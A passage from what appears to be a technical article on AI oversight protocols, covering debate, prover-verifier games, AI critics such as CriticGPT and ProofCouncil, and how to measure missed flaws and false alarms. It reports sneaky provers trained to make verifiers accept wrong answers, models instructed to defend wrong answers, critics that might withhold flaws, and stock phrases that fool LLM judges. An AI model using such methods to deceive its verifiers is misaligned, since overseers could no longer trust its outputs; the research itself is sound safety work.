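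Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, raised a related objection. He asked what happens if people systematically misjudge certain kinds of claim, since Alice chooses the subclaims and could steer the debate towards those. Irving replied that such a bias could make even a complete examination of the argument go wrong, even before considering how to train the debaters. He called this a big issue that needs more work.

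Barnes saw more promise in a protocol that could detect when the debaters could find a flaw if one existed. Such a protocol could accept a long proof from a mathematician who can quickly tell whether each lemma is right, but reject an argument that divides RSA-2048's possible factors into ranges. Both arguments may be unstable, so the stability condition does not distinguish them.

Pfau proposed testing how often stable arguments exist by asking debaters whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters, but not the judge, would see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different, correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof a textbook author would find natural. Pfau wrote that it was unclear what independent evidence for such a claim would look like.

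## What happens to the critic when the author of the output is the prover?

Debate protects users from false arguments only if the opposing debater is able to expose them. Another group of papers leaves out the opponent. The policy argues for its own output, and a verifier decides whether to accept it. The claim being tested is "this output is good", so if the verifier misses a flaw, that is a soundness failure. The critic no longer has a separate role, because finding flaws is now part of the verifier's job.

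### A prover that always argues for "yes"

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained two neural networks, a prover and a verifier. Training rewards the verifier for answering a yes-or-no question correctly and the prover for getting the verifier to answer "yes", even if the correct answer is "no".

In one of their tasks, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. If it does, the prover learns to send the sign's coordinates, and the verifier checks there. If it doesn't, the prover sends the coordinates of the most convincing patch it can find, and the verifier rejects it.

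Anil and colleagues express completeness and soundness in terms of recall and precision. Completeness requires that some prover can help the verifier recognise every "yes", and soundness requires that no prover can trick it into a wrong "yes".

Whether training produces such a verifier depends on which network commits to a strategy first. The verifier's loss is −log of the probability it gives to the correct answer, and the prover's loss is −log of the probability the verifier gives to "yes". Suppose half the images contain a plus sign and the prover commits first. If the prover sends helpful coordinates, the verifier can learn to be 99 per cent confident in the correct answer. The prover's loss is then about 0.01 on the "yes" images and 4.6 on the "no" images, or 2.3 on average. If the prover sends meaningless messages, a verifier that cannot find the sign alone can only give each answer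 a probability of 0.5, and the prover's loss is about 0.7. The prover therefore does best by revealing nothing, which Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone".

If the verifier commits first, it can choose to accept only when it sees a plus sign at the coordinates the prover sends. The prover then gains by sending the plus sign's true coordinates whenever the image contains one. Anil and colleagues prove that the equilibria of this version are exactly the complete and sound protocols, if the verifier commits before it sees the image and a perfect protocol exists. In such an equilibrium, the prover gives its best reply to the verifier's strategy, which the verifier chose anticipating that reply.

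The experiments also showed that verifiers trained with provers that always cooperated were easy to deceive, which is why the prover has to argue for false claims during training.

### When an equilibrium is not a proof

In Hammond and Adam-Day's programming example, the prover wrote the code it is defending, whereas the prover in the plus-sign task did not draw the image.

Hammond and Adam-Day found that the 2021 theorem depends on restricting the two players' strategies. For example, the prover must send a fixed message for each input instead of choosing one at random. When they relaxed the restrictions, equilibria no longer matched valid proof systems. They proved that, for at least one problem, there is a valid system that never rejects a true claim, but being an equilibrium of the game is neither necessary nor sufficient for being valid.

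A gap of this kind can arise when training rewards average accuracy. Suppose half of the submitted programs are correct, 49 per cent have an ordinary bug and 1 per cent have an overflow bug like the one in the binary search. The verifier has time for only one of two checks, and both accept every correct program:

| Check | Ordinary bugs caught | Overflow bugs caught | Wrong decisions overall | ε_s |
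|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 70% | 70% | 15% | 0.3 |
| B | 100% | 0% | 1% | 1 |

A verifier that maximises its average accuracy will choose check B, so the equilibrium uses B. But B accepts every program with an overflow bug, so it is not a valid proof system. Check A is valid, but using it is not an equilibrium because the verifier would gain by switching to B.

Hammond and Adam-Day write that safety-critical systems should ideally minimise the worst-case loss instead of the average. But a verifier that learns from labelled examples can only minimise the worst case among those examples.

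An average is less dangerous when it applies to completeness. In 2024, Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum introduced self-proving models, which learn to give an answer and then prove it to a fixed verifier specified by hand. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) explain in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that soundness must hold against every prover, but completeness is an average over inputs.

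Suppose a self-proving model convinces the verifier on 95 per cent of inputs. The other 5 per cent may all be of one kind, which would make the model useless for that kind of question but would not make the verifier more likely to accept a wrong answer. Relying on a critic's average accuracy is more dangerous, because people use the outputs whose flaws it misses.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the game to language models that solve grade-school maths problems. One model plays two provers. It earns rewards for convincing the verifier of correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong solutions in the sneaky role. The verifier is a smaller model that gives each solution a score v between 0 and 1.

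The reward must always be higher for a solution that fits the prover's role than for one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, it must increase with the score v. One reward that meets both conditions is v for a solution that fits and −1 for any other. A sneaky prover would then receive 0.8 for a wrong solution that scores 0.8, but −1 for a correct solution, however convincing.

Training alternates between the verifier and the prover. The verifier learns from solutions the provers wrote in earlier rounds, and uses the known answers to tell which are correct. The prover then learns to convince the new verifier. Over several rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier became harder to fool. People checking solutions under time pressure became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but worse at judging the sneaky ones.

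The sneaky prover is the closest thing to a critic in this game, but it writes flawed solutions of its own and never examines the helpful prover's. The verifier learns from those flawed solutions what convincing errors look like, and then has to spot errors in new solutions by itself.

Kirchner and colleagues also narrow the definition of soundness. Their verifier only has to reject wrong solutions from provers in the same model family as the helpful one, because they want to know whether one AI system can trust another of a certain size, architecture and training. In the experiments, they relax this requirement further by testing the verifier against a limited set of attacks. They note that more comprehensive attacks would come closer to measuring soundness.

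Their definition of completeness, on the other hand, is stricter than usual. It requires the helpful prover's solution to be correct as well as the verifier to accept it. If the policy is the helpful prover and submits a program, the two definitions classify the results as follows:

| Program | Verifier | Kirchner and colleagues | Hammond and Adam-Day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepts | No failure | No failure |
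| Correct | Rejects | Completeness failure | Completeness failure |
| Flawed | Accepts | Completeness and soundness failure | Soundness failure |
| Flawed | Rejects | Completeness failure | No failure |

In the last row, the policy made a mistake and the verifier caught it. Under Kirchner and colleagues' definition, a low completeness score may therefore reflect a weak policy rather than a verifier that rejects good work.

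Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object to mixing completeness and correctness in this way. In their version, completeness requires only that the verifier accept the prover's solution if its answer is correct, as in the last column of the table.

They also split the prover's work between two models. A solver first learns to get as many answers right as possible. A translator then rewrites each solution so that the verifier can check it, without changing the answer. A sneaky version of the translator writes convincing arguments for wrong answers.

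Kim and Lee's translator is meant to avoid what Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kirchner and colleagues' prover reached about 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 80 per cent for a model trained only to be correct. On 1,024 test maths problems, Kim and Lee's solver got 57.0 per cent right alone and 56.9 per cent with the translator, while a prover trained in the ordinary game got 22.3 per cent. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary prover may also have done badly because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

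However, accuracy does not show how well the verifier works. The solver gets 43 per cent of the problems wrong, and the faithful translator has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong. In their proof, Kim and Lee point out that the faithful and sneaky translators then have the same task of making the verifier accept a wrong answer. They did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

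### A critic inside the verifier

Suppose the developers now add a critic that reads the policy's code and lists possible bugs, which the verifier considers before deciding. An interactive proof with one prover has only two parties, the prover and the verifier. The critic doesn't argue that the code is good, so it must be part of the verifier.

The definition assumes that the verifier follows its program, so a critic that stays silent doesn't count as a dishonest party. It only weakens the verifier, raising ε_s. The completeness condition in the critique game described what an honest critic would achieve, but the single-prover definition has no separate condition for the critic. None of the theorems about these games sets a minimum for how hard the critic must search.

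Treating the critic and the judge together as the verifier can hide the cause of an error. In the earlier example with 1,000 outputs, the scheme missed 15 of 100 flaws. Suppose the critic found nothing in ten of those cases, and in the other five it found the flaw but the judge dismissed the critique. The developers need a better critic for the ten and a better judge for the five, but under this description all 15 are the same kind of soundness failure.

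*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) contains a formal version of this merger, in which a debate whose honest opponent is efficient collapses to a single-prover protocol with the same guarantees. This works because the verifier can run the honest opponent, Bob, itself. The soundness condition for debate already assumes an honest Bob, so the combined verifier is sound against every Alice the condition covers. Completeness holds against any Bob, so it holds against this one.

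The combined verifier also has to do Bob's work, using a Bob that follows the honest strategy. If Bob is a trained model, we may not know whether he does. The two-prover definition explicitly assumes that he does, whereas the single-prover version includes this in the assumption that the verifier is trustworthy.

### ProofCouncil's critic

*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for research mathematics in which one instance of GPT-5.5-Pro writes proofs and another, called the critic, reviews them. The critic lists gaps and errors and decides whether the proof is complete and correct. No separate judge checks its objections. The author is therefore the prover, and the critic acts as the verifier.

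The system entered FirstProof, a challenge with ten research problems that had no publicly available solutions. Expert referees judged six of its proofs correct up to at most minor revisions. On two other occasions, the critic and the referees clearly disagreed, or so the reports suggest:

- On problem 8, the critic accepted a proof that the referees rejected. The proof relied on a technical assertion that neither the author nor the cited references had proved.
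- On problem 3, which is one of the six, the critic rejected every version, although the referees judged the submitted proof correct up to minor revisions.

If the author is the prover, problem 8 is a soundness failure and problem 3 is a completeness failure. The second label is debatable, because a strict verifier may be right to reject a proof that still needs minor revisions.

Schmitt and colleagues later gave the proof for problem 8 to GPT-5.5-Pro again. The model partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. After seeing a human solution, it recommended major revisions. After also seeing the referees' reports, it agreed with high confidence that the central assertion was unproved. So the model could recognise the flaw once someone had pointed it out, and a separate critic might have helped if it had found the flaw first.

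The system uses two kinds of critic. One has a memory of the earlier rounds, and a fresh critic without that memory must confirm any proof it accepts. On problem 10, the critic with the memory accepted seven versions of a proof that the referees judged incomplete, and fresh critics rejected all seven.

The author can also revise a rejected proof and submit it again. If each wrong version had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting past the critics, the chance that at least one of 20 wrong versions would get through is about 64 per cent. The risk over a whole session can therefore exceed the bound on ε_s for a single proof.

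Schmitt and colleagues also tried the system on open problems from other mathematicians. Two of the 21 reviewed outputs solved an easier problem than the one intended. Schmitt and colleagues think the critic is unlikely to catch such mistakes, because it shares the author's reading of the problem.

### Random checks instead of a search for flaws

Zhang and colleagues study a human verifier, and their theorems account for the verifier's mistakes. Their main example is a conference schedule written by a language model. The claim that the schedule has no conflicts consists of J requirements, such as that a speaker's two sessions do not overlap. In each round, the organiser picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the records.

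If the schedule has a conflict, a correctly executed check passes with probability at most q = 1 − 1/J. If the organiser executes each check correctly with probability at least c, the bound becomes 1 − c(1 − q). Each passed check multiplies the evidence by the reciprocal of this bound. The organiser rejects the schedule at the first failed check and accepts it once the evidence reaches 1/δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under this rule, the probability of accepting a schedule with a conflict is at most δ, however the model answers.

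With 100 requirements, c = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the organiser needs 332 passed checks. That is more than three times the number of requirements, because a single conflict is hard to hit at random. If every mistake by the organiser made a check fail, even a good schedule would almost certainly fail at least one.

The organiser may also follow up entries that look suspicious, as a critic would. This may well find conflicts sooner, but Zhang and colleagues' guarantee has to hold even if the follow-ups find none, so the bound counts only the random checks. If the organiser has a 50 per cent chance in each round of following a hunch instead of picking at random, the number of passed checks needed rises to 665.

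Random checks work much better if a bad schedule always breaks many requirements. If a bad schedule breaks at least 20 of the 100 requirements and the organiser executes 99 per cent of checks correctly, 14 passed checks are enough. A good schedule then passes them all with probability at least 87 per cent, provided the model always supplies the right entries.

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which a language model took the verifier's place. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correct answers to 198 graduate-level science questions and told it to defend a wrong answer to each. The verifier, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs. When they also told Sonnet to maintain a convincing defence and informed it that the verifier was a smaller model, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 runs.

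The rates of 6.1 and 9.1 per cent do not bound the soundness error because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, they cover only two of the deceptive strategies that a soundness bound must cover. Haiku also did not use the random checks or the evidence threshold that the theorem requires.

The rate varied a lot in their other results. When Sonnet was trying to answer the same science questions correctly, Haiku accepted 7 of its 47 wrong answers (14.9 per cent) without any revision. On harder questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 134 of 417 wrong answers (32.1 per cent) but only 24 of 96 correct ones (25 per cent). Honest mistakes may have got through more often than lies because Sonnet made them mainly on hard questions, where Haiku was also more likely to be wrong, whereas the lies covered easy questions too.

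The runs with honest provers come from an earlier paper by the same researchers. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) write that formal guarantees of soundness and completeness do not carry over to such models, which are unreliable as both provers and verifiers.

### Doing without the second prover

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) return to a single prover in *How to Avoid Debate* because they doubt that two debating models would have equal abilities and the right incentives, or that one of them would be truthful.

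A single prover cannot replace debate for every computation that consults people or a database. If the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore assume something about the computation or the source of the answers.

One option is to assume, as Guan and colleagues do, that the computation is robust, meaning that changing up to a fraction ε of the answers cannot alter the result. A wrong result then requires more false answers than that, and the verifier can look for them in a random sample. If ε is 5 per cent, 59 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding a false answer. When later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover must also send checksums at the start, which make it harder to change the answers during the exchange.

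The other option is to assume that the source computes a low-degree polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree 10 in one variable agree at 10 points at most, so a false description of such a source is wrong almost everywhere. The verifier then needs to consult the source only once. Chen and colleagues suggest databases as an application, since any database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial, but it is much less clear how to do this for human judgement.

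Neither option requires an honest opponent, but some of the protocols have a weaker form of soundness. Two of the protocols for robust computations are sound against provers with unlimited computing power. A faster one and the protocol for polynomials are sound only against provers that run in polynomial time. Guan and colleagues' verifier returns the prover to an earlier saved state, so their guarantee fails if the prover can keep notes in outside storage that the verifier does not reset.

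Chen and colleagues defend robustness by arguing that human judgement is unreliable, so a result that depends on every answer would mean little. They suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional human mistakes, but it does not make a rare flaw easier to find.

The paper's opening example is a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. Suppose it has 200 passages, one of which is wrong, and five people judge each passage. To hide the flaw, the prover has to misreport only three of the 1,000 judgements. The verifier would have to check about 630 of them for a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one, whereas one person could read the whole contract and make only 200.

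## What do experiments with AI critics measure in these terms?

Experiments with AI critics measure how often a particular critic and judge catch the flaws in one set of outputs, and sometimes how often they raise false alarms. In the critique game, where the claim under test is that the output is flawed, the catch rate estimates average completeness and the false alarm rate estimates average soundness error. These estimates do not bound the completeness error or soundness error for other kinds of outputs.

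### Four links between a flaw and its rejection

Four things have to happen before a critique exposes a flawed output:

1. A certificate exists, meaning a critique that shows a real flaw and that this judge is able to check.
2. The critic finds it.
3. The critic reports it.
4. The judge upholds it.

If E, F, R and U stand for these four events, the chance that the scheme catches a flawed output in this way is:

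P(E) × P(F | E) × P(R | E, F) × P(U | E, F, R)

Each factor after the first is the chance that a link holds, given that all the earlier ones held. Suppose a policy produces 100 flawed outputs, and 96 of them have a certificate. The critic finds 92 of the certificates and reports 90, and the judge upholds 85. The product is 96/100 × 92/96 × 90/92 × 85/90, or 0.85. A perfect judge would raise this only to 0.90, because the judge never receives a certificate for the other ten outputs. If all four factors were 0.90, the scheme would catch only about 66 per cent of flawed outputs.

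The first factor depends on the judge as well as the output. A list of 1.5 billion elements is a certificate of the binary search bug for a judge with a large enough computer, but perhaps not for one who can only read the code.

Completeness in the critique game assumes that the critic follows the honest strategy and reports what it finds, so the third factor is 1. An experiment measures an actual critic, which may not follow that strategy. If the critic stays silent, the result looks the same whether it missed the flaw or withheld it. A critic that reports everything it finds during a test may also behave differently later.

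The formula leaves out cases where the judge upholds an invalid critique of an output that happens to be flawed, so the share of flawed outputs that the scheme rejects can be higher than the product.

### Recall, false alarms and precision

Most experiments report some of the following statistics. Here a "positive" is an output against which the judge upholds a critique:

| Statistic | Definition | Meaning in the critique game |
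|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of flawed outputs against which the judge upholds a critique | Average completeness |
| False-positive rate | Share of good outputs against which the judge upholds a critique | Average soundness error |
| Precision | Share of outputs with an upheld critique that are flawed | Neither |

Precision is neither, because it also depends on how common flaws are. If r is the recall, f the false-positive rate and π the share of outputs that are flawed, precision is πr / (πr + (1 − π)f). The critic and judge in the earlier example have a recall of 85 per cent and a false-positive rate of 2 per cent. With the same critic and judge, precision falls from 98 per cent when half of all outputs are flawed to 83 per cent when a tenth are and 30 per cent when one in a hundred is.

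*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) gives the same formula for language models that check other models' answers, but it calls an answer "positive" when the verifier accepts it. A false positive is therefore a missed flaw, meaning a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of the errors that automatic verifiers make, uses the term in the same way. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) and *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), however, a false positive is a false alarm, meaning a valid proof that the verifier rejects. Comparing the "false-positive rates" in two papers can therefore mean comparing missed flaws with false alarms.

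### Critiques of summaries

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues tested whether critiques from a language model help people find flaws in summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, and people listed as many flaws as they could. Some of them also saw critiques by the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. An early trial compared different numbers of critiques:

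| Help from the model | Critiques found per answer | Minutes per answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.74 | 6.27 |
| 4 critiques | 1.06 | 5.82 |
| 8 critiques | 1.31 | 6.26 |

With eight critiques to look at, people found 77 per cent more critiques per answer without taking longer. This result doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knew how many flaws the summaries contained, and some of the extra critiques may have been wrong. In the main experiment, people found something to criticise in 54 per cent of the model's own summaries without help and 78 per cent with help. That increase could likewise come from flaws that people had missed, from false alarms, or from both.

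Saunders and colleagues asked people to write misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-detect flaw, and to describe that flaw. Other people found the intended flaw in 27 per cent of cases without help and 45 per cent with the model's help, each with a standard error of 5 percentage points. The 45 per cent figure is recall on planted flaws, so it estimates average completeness for the person and the model together rather than the model alone, because the person could also find the flaw without the model.

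The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 73 per cent of the critiques valid when reviewers worked alone and 71 per cent when they had help. These figures measure precision over critiques instead of outputs. Precision hardly changed, but reviewers with help wrote more critiques, both valid and invalid. Valid critiques per answer rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Every one of these summaries had a planted flaw, so the figures don't show how often reviewers would have wrongly rejected a good summary.

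### Recognising a flaw and explaining it

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model can detect flaws that it cannot explain. They had the model write two answers and compared two ways of choosing the better one. In the first, the model scored each answer for how likely it was to contain a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, and a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. If scoring leads to better choices than critiques, the model seems to detect flaws that it doesn't explain in its critiques.

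For summaries, scoring led to better choices than critiques did, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. Scoring also led to better choices on a logic task in which the model had to find true-or-false values for variables that make a formula true. But critiques did better when the task was to add two six-digit numbers or answer questions about a text.

The gap can come from either of the first two links. In the logic task, every wrong answer has a certificate, which is a part of the formula that the answer leaves false. If the model classifies an answer as wrong but its critique fails, it hasn't found that part. With summaries, there may be no certificate to find. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might recognise the writing style of a person whose summaries often have flaws. This would improve its score without giving it a flaw to show the judge.

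The comparison also favors critiques, because a person checks them against the truth, while nobody checks the model's scores. This may be why critiques did better on the simpler tasks. In another test, where no person checked the critiques, the model had to tell honest summaries from misleading ones. It did worse when it relied on the best of several critiques than when it scored the summaries directly.

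People also found fewer flaws in larger models' summaries. They found none in over 30 per cent of the best models' summaries, compared with less than 15 per cent for the worst. The larger models' critiques of their own summaries improved even faster. That is encouraging, but nobody had trained these models to write summaries that survive criticism. Saunders and colleagues did not know whether the trend would continue if both the answers and the critiques were trained with reinforcement learning.

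### Critiques of code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to computer programs. They trained CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, to comment on Python code that ChatGPT had written. To obtain code with known bugs, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractors were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, although this rule was not strict.

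The contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code. They rated each critique overall and on whether it caught the inserted bug, covered all the serious problems, or included invented bugs or nitpicks. A second model learned to predict the overall rating, and the critic learned through reinforcement learning to write critiques with high predicted ratings.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and secondarily because they didn't know particular software libraries or the bugs were hard. When the bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, contractors preferred the model's critique to a human one 63 per cent of the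 time. That figure also reflects style and general usefulness, so it doesn't measure either kind of error.

The share of inserted bugs that a critic catches estimates its average completeness, and McAleese and colleagues describe it as similar to recall. But their method of inserting bugs fixes the first link at 1, because somebody had already explained every bug in words. Their second test set has the same limitation, since it consists of bugs that people had already noticed in ChatGPT's code. Neither set would include a flaw that nobody can explain to a judge.

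The invented bugs do not measure soundness error, since soundness concerns correct code and every program in the two test sets has a known bug. A critic could invent bugs more or less often in correct code than in flawed code, and these tests would not show it. McAleese and colleagues tested only flawed code because many of ChatGPT's unaltered answers have no serious problem for a critic to find.

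Longer critiques catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues generate 28 candidate critiques for each program and choose the one with the highest s + λn, where s is the predicted rating, n is the number of passages the critique comments on and λ is a weight they set. Suppose one critique comments on two passages and has a predicted rating of 1.0, while another comments on five and has a rating of 0.4. With λ = 0.1, they would choose the shorter critique, since the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, but with λ = 0.3 the totals are 1.6 and 1.9, so they would choose the longer one.

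A larger λ therefore makes the critic more likely to include the real bug, but it also gives the judge more false claims to reject. In another experiment, contractors edited CriticGPT's comments, often deleting some and less often adding their own. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones, so a person checking the comments can remove some of the critic's false alarms, apparently without losing many real bugs.

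### Both error rates for recent models

By 2026, several studies had tested models on both valid and invalid work. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, gave eleven models 888 university-level proofs that other models had written and experts had labelled. Each model decided whether a proof was valid and explained why, so it acted as both critic and judge. A separate model then compared the explanation with the experts' notes. Six of the eleven models did as follows:

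| Model | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 73.3% | 55.1% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 21.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.9% | 51.5% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49.0% | 39.1% | 6.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.7% | 32.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 3.6% |

When the claim is that a proof is flawed, the first column of figures estimates average completeness and the last estimates average soundness error. The models that caught the most invalid proofs also rejected the most valid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 rarely rejected a valid proof, but it accepted 62 per cent of the invalid ones.

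The middle column is closer to the product of the four links. About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections were based on wrong or incomplete reasons, which a careful judge might have dismissed. Across all eleven models, requiring the reasons to be right as well lowers the share of invalid proofs rejected by an average of 12.3 percentage points.

These rates apply to a selected set of proofs. Kong and colleagues had another model check each proof several times and kept the plausible proofs on which its verdicts varied. The rates could be quite different for proofs that a policy produces in ordinary use.

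Kong and colleagues' own grading system runs a specially trained verifier eight times and accepts a proof only if it passes every time. Like the scheme with several critics, where one upheld critique is enough to reject an output, this makes it more likely that correct work is rejected. If GPT-5.5 checked each valid proof eight times and its false alarms were independent, it would reject 85 per cent of them at least once. The real figure would probably be lower, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Kong and colleagues also had to add about 1,200 repaired proofs to their verifier's training data, because training mostly on flawed proofs can teach a verifier to reject too much.

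*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* describes a similar problem with prompts for small models. Prompts that found errors well rejected up to 37.3 per cent of correct proofs, so it took a second search to find combinations of prompts that also accepted correct proofs.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* reports a more favourable result from a smaller test. An AI agent that checks each step found the fatal flaw in all ten invalid proofs and passed eight of the eleven valid ones. But ten proofs are too few to show that the agent rarely misses such flaws, because an agent that misses a quarter of them would still have about a 6 per cent chance of catching all ten.

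The three valid proofs that did not pass show that it can be hard to say what counts as a false alarm. One of them divided by numbers that could be zero under the problem's definition. The agent called this a flaw, and a reader who applies the definition strictly might agree. The human expert assumed the numbers were positive, as they usually are in that field.

### A policy that learns to pass the test

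Even a perfect test result gives little information about kinds of flaw that are absent from the test. Suppose a critic catches all 300 flaws in a random sample. A developer can then be 95 per cent confident that the critic misses less than about 1 per cent of such flaws on average. But if one in every 10,000 flaws is of a kind that the critic always misses, there is a 97 per cent chance that the sample contains none of these. As in the earlier example with 1,000 outputs, training could then lead the policy to produce more of the flaws that the critic misses, and the 1 per cent limit would no longer apply.

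Inputs chosen to fool a judge can raise the rate at which it accepts wrong answers. According to *Checking the Checkers*, submitting a single symbol or a stock opening phrase raised the average rate to 80.6 per cent for Llama-3-70B and 66.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B. The rate was 14.6 per cent for GPT-4o and 6.0 per cent for o1. When researchers searched for text to fool each judge individually, judges accepted more than 90 per cent of wrong answers in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. With more realistic additions to the text, the rate was between 27.5 and 58 per cent for judges based on Llama and at most 23 per cent for those based on Qwen and Gemma.

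These are mostly older models, and newer ones may resist such tricks. The judges also assessed whole answers, whereas in the critique game the policy has to get past a critic that searches for flaws. That might be harder, but the critic is a language model too, and a high average score does not show how it would respond to outputs from a policy trained to get past it.

A judge can also fail without anyone trying to fool it. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-5 judged 48 proofs of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 proofs contained critical errors. GPT-5 accepted seven, so its verdicts were right about 85 per cent of the time, but every proof it accepted was wrong. Taking a majority vote over five verdicts did not fix this, nor did showing GPT-5 a correct solution.

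### A benchmark without an answer key

Marro and colleagues go further and use critiques to define what counts as a correct answer. They call a field "witness-admitting" if wrong answers in it have certificates that a judge can check by reading only a short part of the answer. In other words, they assume that the first of the four links holds. They chose mathematics because it comes close to satisfying this assumption, and they acknowledge that only some fields satisfy it fully.

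The judge has a limited budget and can uphold a critique, reject it or leave it unresolved. An answer is "critique-resilient" if the critics produce no valid critique showing that it is incorrect or too obscure to check. Whether an answer qualifies depends on the critics, the judge and the budget, so a wrong answer can count as correct until a better critic finds the error. A good answer must also be clear, because a correct one can fail if it leaves out too many steps.

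Their demand for a sound judge concerns the claim that an answer is flawed, so it is consistent with their concession about trading soundness for completeness, which concerns the claim that the answer is good.

The judges were mostly language models. Eight models took part: GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale, Llama 4 Maverick, Phi-4, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. Each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, and the other seven tried to answer it. The questioner then accepted each answer or wrote a critique. The questioner and answerer debated each critique for up to five turns each, and the other six models judged it. If they weren't unanimous, a person with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decided.

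This procedure doesn't guarantee that the judge is sound. The judges are instructed to treat a concession by the answerer as confirmation that the critique is right, so a model that gives in too easily could lose with a correct answer. The models may also make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent judges, so agreement among six models is probably weaker evidence than it appears.

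The rules can also count a flawed answer as correct after the critic has objected. If the critic names an error other than the actual one, the judges are to reject the critique. The critic may well have detected that something was wrong, but it did not find a certificate.

The questioners objected to 618 of the 1,819 answers. The final totals imply that 593 of these objections succeeded and 25 failed. People had to decide only 44 of the 618. The 96 per cent success rate suggests that the questioners seldom objected without good reason, at least in the judges' opinion. But this rate measures only precision, so it doesn't account for errors in the answers that the questioners accepted.

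Marro and colleagues used the results to rank the models. In their statistical model, the probability that an answer survives is 1 / (1 + e^−(β − α − δ)), where β is the strength of the answerer, α is the strength of the questioner and δ adjusts for the question. If β exceeds α + δ by 1, for example, the answer survives 73 per cent of the time. The fitted model correctly predicted 92.2 per cent of the results on questions not used to fit it, compared with 64.6 per cent for always guessing the more common result. The ranking also agreed well with three benchmarks based on mathematics competitions (rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.85). But a ranking can be accurate even if many wrong answers survive, as long as the missed errors don't favour some models much more than others.

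To check the critics, Marro and colleagues compared their verdicts with those of a stronger model, GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 agreed with 88 to 96 per cent of each model's critiques, including 95 per cent of those by GPT-3.5, which had answered only 16 per cent of questions correctly. They conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them.

The agreement rates do not separate missed flaws from false alarms. For each model, Marro and colleagues also give an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. All eight scores are within about 0.001 of 2A / (1 + A), where A is the agreement rate. F1 takes this value when the two models never agree on a "negative", so nearly all the agreed verdicts were probably of one kind. If so, a critic could score well by giving the same verdict every time.

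Another check tests more directly for missed flaws. If two answers to the same question contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. GPT-5.4 found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2 per cent) of answers that nobody had proved wrong. The rate was 14.5 to 18.3 per cent for pairs that included GPT-3.5, but at most 0.4 per cent for pairs from the four strongest models. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer wrong answers survive as models improve. That may be right, but the check would miss any error that strong models share, because answers with the same mistake do not contradict each other.
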